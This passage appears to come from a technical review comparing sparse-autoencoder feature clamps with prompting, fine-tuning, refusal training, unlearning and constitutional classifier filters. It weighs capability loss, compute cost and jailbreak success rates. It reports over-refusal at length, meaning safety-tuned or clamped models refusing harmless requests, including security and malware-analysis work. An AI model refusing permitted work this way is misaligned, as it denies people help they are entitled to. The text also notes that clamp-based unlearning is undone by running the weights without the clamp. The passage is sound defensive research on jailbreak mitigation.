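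Herbster and colleagues chose layers and strengths by trait scores and coherence on their test scenarios, so their honesty and compassion scores are probably somewhat optimistic. They did not use MMLU to choose, so their capability figures are more trustworthy. They also tested the same settings, unchanged, on MASK, a separate test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method, 77.1% with the constant vector and 75.5% with the mirror. The honesty gain therefore carried over to new data, but the constant vector did about as well as the boundary methods, so any advantage of the boundary lies in the capability it preserves.

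The conditional clamp on Phi-3 Mini used a ready-made classifier with no threshold to tune, so its benchmark scores are a fair test of the gating. Its refusal rate is a less fair test because O'Brien and colleagues chose the feature partly using 250 prompts from the same Wild Guard test set.

*REINS* has the best evidence of this kind. Ding, Xu and colleagues fixed their settings on calibration data and used them unchanged for MMLU-Pro, GPQA and three outside collections of harmful requests. The unsteered model gave harmful answers to about half of these requests, and REINS was the only method that greatly reduced harmful answers on all three collections while producing coherent refusals. But the main comparison there left out the gate, so it is weak evidence on whether the gate would open for unfamiliar attacks. Without the gate, REINS also loses almost 5 points on the capability tests.

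*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* and *GAPS* compare methods along a curve of possible trade-offs. These curves show what each method can achieve at its best strength settings, and a developer who fixes one strength in advance may get worse results.

A developer can check any of these designs without labelled answers by running the frozen gate or threshold on a sample of ordinary requests and recording how often it acts and how far it moves the activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, this check would have revealed the misplaced honesty boundary before anyone ran MMLU.

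## Comparison with prompting, fine-tuning and refusal training

Gates and caps make a clamp less damaging, but an operator may be able to get the same behaviour without changing any activations. An evaluator comparing a clamp with the alternatives has to consider both the effect on the target behaviour and the loss of capability. In Phi-3 Mini, the refusal clamp at 10 lowered MMLU by 10.2 points and a system prompt about safety lowered it by 0.8, but the clamp raised refusals of harmful prompts by 32 points, compared with only 11 for the system prompt. A weaker clamp would have done less damage.

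To compare the methods fairly, researchers can either adjust them until their effects on the target behavior are equal and then compare the capability losses, or run each method at many strengths and compare the full curves of loss against effect. A single comparison at unequal effects is enough only if one method has both the larger effect and the smaller loss.

Few published comparisons meet this standard. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared curves for several kinds of steering but showed retrained models as single points. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) reached almost the same accuracy by steering and by fine-tuning, then counted the correct answers that each method had made incorrect. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with steering at a single steering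 strength, which makes effect and loss harder to separate.

### System prompts and attention steering

O'Brien and colleagues tested two alternatives to the clamp on Phi-3 Mini. The first was a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before responding. The second, attention steering, used the same prompt and made 64 of the model's attention heads (the parts that carry information between tokens) focus more on it.

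| Phi-3 Mini | Unmodified | System prompt | Attention steering | Clamp at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.33% | 69.50% | 91.60% | 90.65% |
| Harmless Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.03% | 18.10% | 56.40% | 40.63% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 21.60% | 55.20% | 71.50% | 36.40% |
| MMLU | 68.80% | 68.00% | 56.30% | 58.62% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.00% | 67.20% | 63.80% | 60.11% |
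| GSM8K | 82.50% | 83.50% | 69.10% | 69.98% |

Attention steering and the clamp produced nearly the same refusal rate on harmful Wild Guard prompts, so their capability losses can be compared directly. Both lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores by 10 to 14 points. Attention steering hurt TruthfulQA scores less but made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Large losses on unrelated tasks are therefore not unique to SAE features.

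The system prompt barely reduced performance on knowledge and arithmetic, but it increased over-refusal. On XSTest, it raised refusals of harmful prompts by 6 points and refusals of harmless ones by almost 34. An evaluator who ran only capability benchmarks would have missed the over-refusal.

O'Brien and colleagues did not report a clamp on Phi-3 Mini that matches the system prompt's refusal rate. The nearest case is the clamp of 1.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, which had a similar effect on harmful Wild Guard prompts. It lowered the MMLU score three times as much as the prompt did in Phi-3 Mini, but raised refusals of harmless Wild Guard prompts by only 4 points, compared with 12 for the prompt. If the same held within one model, which nobody has tested, an operator would be choosing between a small loss of knowledge and more refusals of harmless requests.

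The ranking on multi-turn attacks is less certain. The system prompt cut the attack success rate from 80% to 8% when the goal was malware, but the rate rose from 88% to 97% when the goal was instructions for a Molotov cocktail. The clamp at 12 brought these rates to 40% and 45%. The average attack success rate was 67.70% with attention steering, higher than the unmodified model's 55.92%. This average more than doubled when the system-prompt run was repeated, so only very large differences between methods are meaningful here.

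### Automatic steering and a plain instruction

Sprejer and colleagues compared prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a user's description of a behaviour, generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets, and chooses a value for each feature. For the prompting condition, the researchers put the same description into the prompt.

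The experiment used 14 behaviours, such as being concise, humorous, empathetic or misleading, and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B had to reason step by step before choosing an answer. GPT-4o mini then rated each response from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the behaviour.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
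| 8B, no instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but accuracy was 20 points lower than with the prompt in the 8B model and 13 points lower in the 70B model. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. However, the prompt preserved accuracy partly because it changed behaviour so little, raising the behaviour score by only 0.20 in the 8B model and 0.02 in the 70B model. A more forceful prompt might have matched Auto Steer's effect on behaviour, but its effect on accuracy is unknown.

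Results also differed widely between behaviours, which the average behaviour scores don't show. Answers to exam questions are already professional and analytical, so steering towards those behaviours could change little. Humour and emotion were almost absent without steering. Auto Steer produced them strongly, but accuracy in the 8B model fell to 32% for humour and 33% for emotion. Steering towards an educational style lowered it further, to 25%, the level of guessing. Of the styles the researchers single out in the 70B model, the motivational style reduced accuracy the most, to 36%.

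Formatting errors may explain some of the accuracy loss, since the researchers counted a response without a proper answer tag as wrong. They report that missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text. Across individual responses, coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.302 in the 8B model and 0.307 in the 70B model. Responses with coherence near 1 were right 30% to 35% of the time, and those rated 5 were right 70% to 90% of the time. Coherence therefore accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether an answer is right, so a coherence score can't replace an accuracy test.

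Combining prompting with Auto Steer in the 8B model gave better scores than Auto Steer alone on all three measures. In the 70B model, the combination recovered some accuracy and coherence but weakened the behaviour. Sprejer and colleagues used only Auto Steer's default strength, and nobody has tested whether combining a prompt with gentler steering would do better. Their results are good evidence against that default, but they don't show how much accuracy feature steering would lose if it changed behaviour only as much as the prompt did.

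The Eiffel Tower experiment in Llama 3.1 8B favors prompting more clearly. When instructed to mention the tower in every answer, the model scored higher than the steered model on mentioning the tower, following the request and fluency, with a combined score of 1.67 out of 2 compared with 0.44. No matching is needed, since the prompt had both the larger effect and the smaller loss. However, this task is easy for a prompt because the instruction names exactly what the answer must contain.

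### Fine-tuning and the dispute over AxBench

Wu and colleagues made the widest comparison with fine-tuning. For each of 500 concepts, they tried to make two Gemma 2 models bring the concept into answers to ordinary requests. They combined ratings for the concept, relevance and fluency into an overall score out of 2, with the same formula as Yang and colleagues. For each concept, they used half of the requests to choose each steering method's strength and the other half to test it.

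| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (learned edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA (training small matrices added to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The scores are averages over the two layers tested in each model. Prompting scored much higher in the larger model, while SAE steering stayed near the bottom. But the overall score combines the target effect with damage to the answer, so a low score could mean that the concept never appeared or that the answer was badly degraded. Wu and colleagues also varied the strength of each steering method. Relevance fell steadily as strength rose, and at any given level of relevance, ReFT-r1 expressed the concept best. This allows a fair comparison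 among the steering methods, but prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to vary in the same way.

The concepts came from automatic labels for the SAE's own features. If a label was wrong, steering with that feature pushed the model towards something other than the concept being scored. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that label quality explains part of the poor result. When they instead chose the feature that best detected the concept in text, the average score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This fits the earlier evidence that the inputs that activate a feature are a poor guide to what it does.

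In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov nearly tripled SAE scores by keeping only features with a clear effect on the model's output. Tripling the AxBench scores for the 9B model would give about 0.57 in one layer and 0.42 in the other. These scores would be level with the better steering methods, near or somewhat below LoRA, and far below prompting. The filter also makes the task easier by removing concepts for which the SAE has no effective feature.

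Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used true clamps, with the reconstruction error restored and the clamp on at every token. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to user-applied tags, such as "baseball", on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each of the best matches, they chose a clamp value between 100 and 575. Features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but LoRA was tested there on AxBench's own concepts, which are less simple than the tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on those concepts, so LoRA might have too. Only running LoRA on the same tags could show whether clamping equals it.

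Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with prompting is more informative about capability cost, because the clamped and prompted models had similar ratings for expressing the concept. The clamped model still had a lower overall score, so most of the gap must lie in relevance and fluency. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for production.

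### Equal accuracy, different broken answers

Cho and colleagues steered a model to do better on a benchmark, which allowed a direct comparison with fine-tuning. They looked for SAE features whose activations during answering correlated with correct answers, then added the best feature in each layer, scaled to its average activation on correct answers.

| Gemma 2 2B on MMLU | Unmodified | Feature steering | Fine-tuning |
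|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.21% | 55.48% | 55.75% |
| Wrong answers corrected | – | 697 | 1,616 |
| Right answers broken | – | 182 | 1,108 |

The two methods made almost the same net gain, but fine-tuning turned six times as many correct answers into wrong ones. An operator who wants to keep existing behaviour stable would prefer steering. But these counts come from the benchmark that both methods were meant to improve, so they don't measure the effect on unrelated abilities.

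The advantage also didn't extend to reasoning. When Cho and colleagues tried to improve GSM8K accuracy in the same way, steering lowered it from 54% to an average of 40%, with large variation between runs, and fine-tuning lowered it to 47%. On MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning gained 5 points and steering about half a point.

In a separate test, Cho and colleagues steered Gemma towards refusal, which raised its refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 46.4% to 60.4%. MMLU fell by only 0.2 points, but the steering began at the last token of the prompt and MMLU answers are one letter, so there was little text for it to damage. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2.4% to 21.9%, which doesn't support the paper's statement that over-refusal stayed low. At twice the strength, refusals of harmful requests fell to 7.5%. The test doesn't compare steering with refusal training, because Cho and colleagues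 did not fine-tune a model for refusal.

Steering can work as well as fine-tuning on a narrow task. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They trained small networks to move the model's activations on a syllogism about a concrete subject, such as roses, towards its activations on the same argument written with abstract symbols. On a scale that combines accuracy with resistance to this bias, steering averaged 97.0 on English syllogisms and fine-tuning averaged 95.9.

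Steering also scores slightly higher than fine-tuning in the published averages for other languages, but those averages cover six steered models and only three fine-tuned ones. On the three models with both results, fine-tuning scores about 2 points higher in widely used languages and 3 points higher in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The steering method predicts a new target for each input and needs an extra pass through the model, so its success doesn't carry over to a fixed clamp on an SAE feature.

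### Using the vector during training

A developer can also use a steering vector during fine-tuning and remove it before deployment. Anthropic's work on persona vectors (2025) is the main example. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure takes a short description of a trait and generates the contrasting responses needed to build a steering vector. Subtracting the vector during inference suppresses the trait after training has introduced it.

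Preventative training instead applies the vector while the model learns from data that would teach the trait. If the data would push the model towards flattery, for example, the vector already supplies that push, so training changes the weights less in that direction. The developer removes the vector after training, so the deployed model runs without any artificial shift to its activations.

That removes one source of capability loss, but the training itself may still change other abilities. A fair test would compare MMLU scores for the vector applied at inference, the vector applied during training and an SAE clamp, with the same amount of the trait remaining in each case. No matched figures are available for the clamp, so it is unknown whether preventative training would preserve more capability than clamping.

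### Removing hazardous knowledge

Some developers want a model to lack dangerous knowledge, not just refuse to share it. Unlearning methods usually change the weights to remove that knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tried clamping instead. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which selects features that fire often on hazardous biology text but rarely on harmless biology text, and sets them to a negative value wherever they are active.

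This clamp therefore doesn't change how the model processes ordinary text on which these features are inactive, whereas an always-on refusal clamp does. Farrell and colleagues still found that clamping did worse than RMU, which retrains some of the weights to scramble the model's activations on hazardous text. They trained RMU models with different settings, so the result doesn't depend on a single badly tuned one.

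Khoriaty and colleagues changed the clamping procedure and report that their version retains harmless knowledge better than both earlier approaches. But a method that removes less hazardous knowledge will usually keep more harmless knowledge too, so retention alone doesn't show which method is better. Removal is usually measured with WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A fair comparison would adjust every method to reach the same WMDP score and then compare their scores on harmless subjects, especially ordinary biology.

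A low WMDP score also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Clamping doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without the clamp gets the knowledge back. This may be acceptable when a company runs the model on its own service, but users who can download the weights can leave the clamp out.

### The cost of refusal training

Refusal training can also reduce a model's other abilities. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this in models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. They took s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that other researchers had trained for reasoning, and trained it further on 1,000 refusals. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning about why a request is harmful.

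| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

AIME and MATH500 are mathematics tests. Training on DirectRefusal removed almost all harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse than before it had learned to reason. Training on SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. For each point by which harmful answers fell, the model lost 0.52 points of accuracy with DirectRefusal and 0.24 with SafeChain. As with a clamp, the larger safety gain came with a larger loss of accuracy, although these are two datasets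 and not two strengths of one method.

The size of the loss depended on the model. SafeChain lowered the GPQA accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by only 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the training examples. But it also reduced harmful answers by only 9 points. In a third model, LIMO, it lowered GPQA accuracy by 8 points without reducing harmful answers.

Later work suggests that much of this loss comes from the training examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote existing safety data to resemble what the target model would itself produce. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the original data, using the rewritten data made average reasoning accuracy 30.2% higher for DirectRefusal and 21.2% higher for another dataset, while maintaining safety performance. Reasoning accuracy dropped more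 when the examples were further from the model's own style. As few as ten examples could elicit refusals, so a developer may be able to use far less training than Huang and colleagues did. DirectRefusal's short, fixed reasoning may therefore make it an unusually damaging way to teach refusal and a poor baseline for evaluating a clamp.

Safety training can also cause over-refusal. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts before safety training, 41.2% after training with SafePATH, and 36.4% after training with STAR-1. These are increases of about 40 and 35 percentage points, compared with 15 points on the same prompts for the clamp at 10 in Phi-3 Mini. The models differ too much to conclude that clamping causes less over-refusal, but the results do show that a developer can't assume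 safety training targets harmful requests more precisely than a clamp.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation for why refusal training also makes models refuse some harmless prompts. Training a model to refuse one harmful prompt changes how it responds to other prompts, and the effect is larger when the training gradients for the two prompts are more similar. Other harmful prompts have similar gradients, so refusal generalises to them, but harmless prompts with alarming words can have similar gradients too. In the experiments, safety training blocked more than 90% of attacks on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. Training therefore has an overlap problem similar to the one that affects steering directions.

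Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests can also reduce its capability. On Llama 3.1 8B, *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) reports a significant drop in MMLU with every fine-tuning method tested and no change with its own inference-time method. However, one of the fine-tuned models resisted attacks better on two tests, so the MMLU scores compare methods with unequal effects.

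### The closest head-to-head test

Assogba and colleagues compared SAE steering with trained defences on the same jailbreaks. They used four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, all already safety-trained. To choose features, they took 2,020 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates and measured how the wrapper changed each feature's value on the words of the request itself. They kept the features that changed consistently and ranked them by the size of the change relative to its spread.

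The defence then adds the average difference back:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(m \odot \Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average value of each feature in the plain request minus its value in the wrapped one, $m$ is 1 for the chosen features and 0 for all others, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The change moves the features towards the values they would have without the jailbreak, presumably so that the model's existing refusal training can take effect. This method adds to feature values instead of clamping them, and it usually required tens or hundreds of features, while O'Brien and colleagues clamped one or two.

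Latent adversarial training, one of the trained methods compared with SAE steering, disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was about as safe as steering but kept markedly less utility, measured as the average of MMLU, IFEval and fluency scores. In the other three models, it was safer than steering at any strength. However, each trained model has a fixed balance of safety and utility, which an operator can adjust in a steered model by changing the steering strength.

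The other, Circuit Breakers, fine-tunes a model so that its activations on harmful content become unrelated to what they were before. Its very poor utility score is unfair, because Assogba and colleagues measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, where Circuit Breakers disrupts the output by design. The score was poor because fluency on those answers fell close to zero in every model except Llama, but ordinary users lose nothing when a model responds incoherently to a request for a bomb recipe.

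The steered models mainly got worse at following instructions. Their IFEval scores fell roughly in line with gains in safety, while their MMLU scores stayed almost unchanged even when safety improved substantially. An evaluation based on MMLU alone would therefore have shown little loss. The utility score also does not measure over-refusal, the side effect that rose most with the system prompt on Phi-3 Mini.

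The SAE method beat ordinary steering vectors in all four models, which suggests that careful feature selection can reduce the capability loss. When the researchers removed both parts of the selection procedure in Llama, the steered model became very safe but almost useless. The study is good evidence that SAE steering can compete with trained defences on small models, but it doesn't show how a single-feature clamp would rank against either.

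### Reversibility, speed, data and who pays

An operator can remove a clamp or a system prompt from the next request, or use it only for some customers. Retrained weights are harder to adjust, though a developer can keep a copy of the old ones, or store LoRA's added matrices separately and switch them off. Being able to reverse a change is most useful when a problem appears after deployment, though it doesn't undo answers that users have already acted on.

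Clamping isn't always much faster to set up than training. Huang and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on DirectRefusal in ten minutes, using eight H200 processors. For a much smaller model, Cho and colleagues selected and evaluated their features on 4,000 examples in about nine minutes, using one consumer graphics card. Both relied on earlier work. Cho and colleagues, for example, used SAEs that others had trained. For a model with no public SAE, a developer would have to train one first. With any method, checking that a change stays within a 1-point budget on thousands of questions may take longer than making the change.

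Prompting needs no training data. O'Brien and colleagues found their candidate features from a single refused request, although testing the candidates took 13,000 answers. Fine-tuning needs examples, but these can be cheap. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 144 examples per concept for less than a cent in total. Harmless prompts that resemble the operator's real traffic are harder to obtain, and every method needs them to measure over-refusal.

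The methods also differ in whose answers get worse. If a developer trains refusal into the weights, every company that builds on the model inherits the loss in capability, including those whose users pose little risk. A clamp or prompt lets each operator decide whether to restrict the model, but the operator's users then get worse answers, often without knowing why. Over-refusal mostly affects people whose legitimate work is close to dangerous subjects. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that safety-tuned models are especially prone to refuse requests about securing computer systems and analysing malware, so defenders may lose help they need. An average over all users would barely show this, so the operator should report refusal rates for such groups separately.

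The table lists the nearest comparison for each alternative and what is still missing.

| Alternative to a clamp | Nearest comparison | Equal effects or whole curves? | Result for capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt for refusal | O'Brien and colleagues | No | Prompt kept MMLU and GSM8K; loss at equal refusal **missing** |
| Prompt for a topic | Jørgensen and Hansen | Roughly equal concept ratings | Prompt better overall; effect on reasoning **missing** |
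| Prompt for a style | Sprejer and colleagues | No, one strength | Prompt kept accuracy; loss at equal effect **missing** |
| Attention steering for refusal | O'Brien and colleagues | Nearly equal refusal | Similar losses; clamp refused fewer harmless prompts |
| Fine-tuning for a topic | Jørgensen and Hansen | No, different concepts | **Missing** |
| Steering vector during training | None with a clamp | – | **Missing** |
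| Unlearning by changing weights | Farrell and colleagues | Several RMU settings | RMU better; later clamp at equal removal **missing** |
| Refusal training | Assogba and colleagues, with added features | Curves against single points | Mixed; result for a clamp **missing** |
| Refusal training of reasoning models | None with a clamp | – | **Missing** |

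## Comparison with input and output filters, and the cost of running each

A filter only blocks exchanges and doesn't change the model's computation, so any answer it lets through is the one the unmodified model would have given. Its drawbacks are false refusals, delay and extra computation.

A filter can lower a capability benchmark score only by blocking questions. A filter that blocks 0.05% of questions would stop about seven of the 14,000 in MMLU, so accuracy would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points. But a filter against chemical weapons would mostly block chemistry questions, so an evaluator should report false refusals by subject as well as overall.

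### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It allowed school chemistry, for example, but not the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model generated training examples from this list, and the researchers fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, on them to produce classifiers.

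One classifier reads the request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can start reading before the answer is complete, but the system can't take back what they have already read. In an early version, a deployment error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

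In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added an estimated 23.7% to the computation. This estimate is based on per-token cost and does not measure delay, which may be small if a classifier runs alongside the model on other hardware.

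Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement describes the increase in refusals as not statistically significant, but its error bars are calculated as if the guarded and unguarded rates came from separate samples. A filter can only add refusals, so if both rates come from the same answers, the filter caused all 19 extra refusals. The size of the increase could still vary in another sample of conversations, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points.

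False refusal rates vary among filters, just as capability loss varies among clamps. An early prototype that Sharma and colleagues tuned for robustness refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Their improved method, applied to a broader constitution that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, had a false refusal rate of about 1.74%.

### How a cascade saves computation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the request classifier with one that reads each answer together with its request. This stopped more attacks but raised the filter's computation by half. To reduce it again, they used a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the small classifier takes $c_1$ units of computation per exchange, the large one takes $c_2$, and the small one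 passes on a fraction $f$ of exchanges, the average is

$$c_1 + f\,c_2$$

In their first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much computation as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic to it. If the large classifier's computation is $c_2 = 1$, the average computation is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so most further savings had to come from the small classifier.

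They therefore replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the guarded model:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ contains the activations at a token, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An SAE encoder computes one feature's value in almost the same way, but the probe never changes the activations. The model has already computed $x$, so the probe adds very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. The researchers also averaged the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token wouldn't cause a harmless answer to be flagged.

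In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores. With $c_1$ close to zero, the average computation is 0.055 units, an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43. The researchers also report an eightfold saving.

The probe can flag many harmless exchanges because flagging one only sends it to the larger classifier and doesn't refuse it. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring live traffic without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of those the probe had sent to the larger classifier.

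| System | Computation, with the older design set to 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system's overhead of 3.5% is a share of the older filter's overhead, not of Claude's own computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% if the system guards Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is consistent with the 3.5% figure, since 3.5% of the older filter's 23.7% overhead is 0.8%.

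Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the cascade, perhaps different thresholds. Anthropic's post also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper gives it as a share of all queries. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, so the share of traffic wrongly refused may be lower than 0.05%.

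Google has taken a similar approach to cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. It made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone while sending 8% of inputs to Flash, though the error bars were wide. The paper also reports that such a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its inference cost, which would require sending Flash far fewer inputs.

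Probes that Google trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where averaging over all the tokens can dilute a short harmful passage. Taking the highest score instead of an average helped, but Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did little against attackers who adapt to the filter. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is another reason to base the decision on a second classifier.

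### Refusal rates on different prompts

With its refusal feature clamped at 10, Phi-3 Mini refused 40.63% of the harmless prompts in Wild Guard and 36.40% of those in XSTest. These rates are not comparable with the cascade's 0.05%, because the tests' harmless prompts were chosen to resemble harmful requests, and ordinary traffic contains few such prompts.

Anthropic's own thresholds show how much the choice of prompts matters. Sharma and colleagues allowed their filter to add up to 5 percentage points of refusals on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, but only 0.5 points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. XSTest is also too small for its refusal rate to be compared directly with the filter's rate on production traffic. It has 250 harmless prompts, so a single refusal is 0.4%, eight times the filter's production rate.

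The clamp at 10 raised refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts by 14.8 points. Assuming the clamp caused no other false refusals, a service's overall refusal rate would rise by about 0.15 points if 1% of its traffic resembled those prompts, and by 0.74 points if 5% did. The true share is unknown, so a clamp's XSTest score can't be converted into a production refusal rate.

Anthropic's classifiers target a few kinds of weapon, while a general refusal feature affects requests about theft, fraud and much else. A filter that broad would probably refuse more harmless requests.

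A fair test would run four versions of one model on the same logged requests: unmodified, clamped, filtered, and both clamped and filtered. The evaluator would first use separate data to adjust the clamp value and the filter's threshold until the clamp and the filter stopped the same share of harmful requests, under the same definition of harm. People who didn't know which version had produced each refusal would then judge whether it was justified. The evaluator would also need to compare answer quality for the clamped versions on the requests they didn't refuse. The filter-only version would need this comparison only if its filter could cut answers short.

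Such a test needs far more requests than most over-refusal benchmarks contain. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, 5,000 conversations would produce two or three refusals. The evaluator would need about 48,000 conversations to estimate that rate to within 0.02 percentage points with 95% confidence.

### The computation a clamp needs

A transformer with $N$ parameters uses roughly $2N$ operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Phi-3 Mini has 3.8 billion parameters, so it uses about 7.6 billion operations per token. Its SAE's encoder has about 75 million weights, so running the whole encoder at every token adds 0.15 billion operations, or about 2%.

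Only 32 features are active at a time, so decoding adds almost nothing if the software skips the zeros. If it multiplies every feature, including the zeros, decoding doubles the total to 4%. Larger SAEs need more computation. The one Assogba and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, and its encoder alone uses about 1.1 billion operations per token, or 7% of the model's 16 billion.

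A clamp on one feature can avoid nearly all of the SAE's computation. For Phi-3 Mini, applying one encoder row and adding one direction takes about 12,000 operations, less than two millionths of the model's computation. But this works only if the clamp restores the reconstruction error; otherwise, the operator has to compute the full reconstruction.

The SAE's encoder must also compute each feature's value separately from the others. ReLU encoders do this, as do JumpReLU encoders, which set a value to zero unless it passes a fixed threshold for that feature. A top-k encoder doesn't, because it keeps only the k largest values at each token. Suppose k is 32, the operator clamps a feature to 10, and the encoder computes a value of 3 for it before the top-k step. If the 32nd-largest value at that token is 2, the encoder keeps the 3 and the clamp adds 7. If the 32nd-largest value is 4, the encoder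 sets the feature to zero and the clamp adds 10. An operator who ran only that feature's row of the encoder would get 3 in both cases, and so would add 7 even in the second.

The resulting error is at most the value that the top-k step would have discarded, and it is zero where the encoder gives zero. The shortcut might therefore work well enough on a top-k SAE, but it is a slightly different intervention, so an evaluator should test the version that will run in the product.

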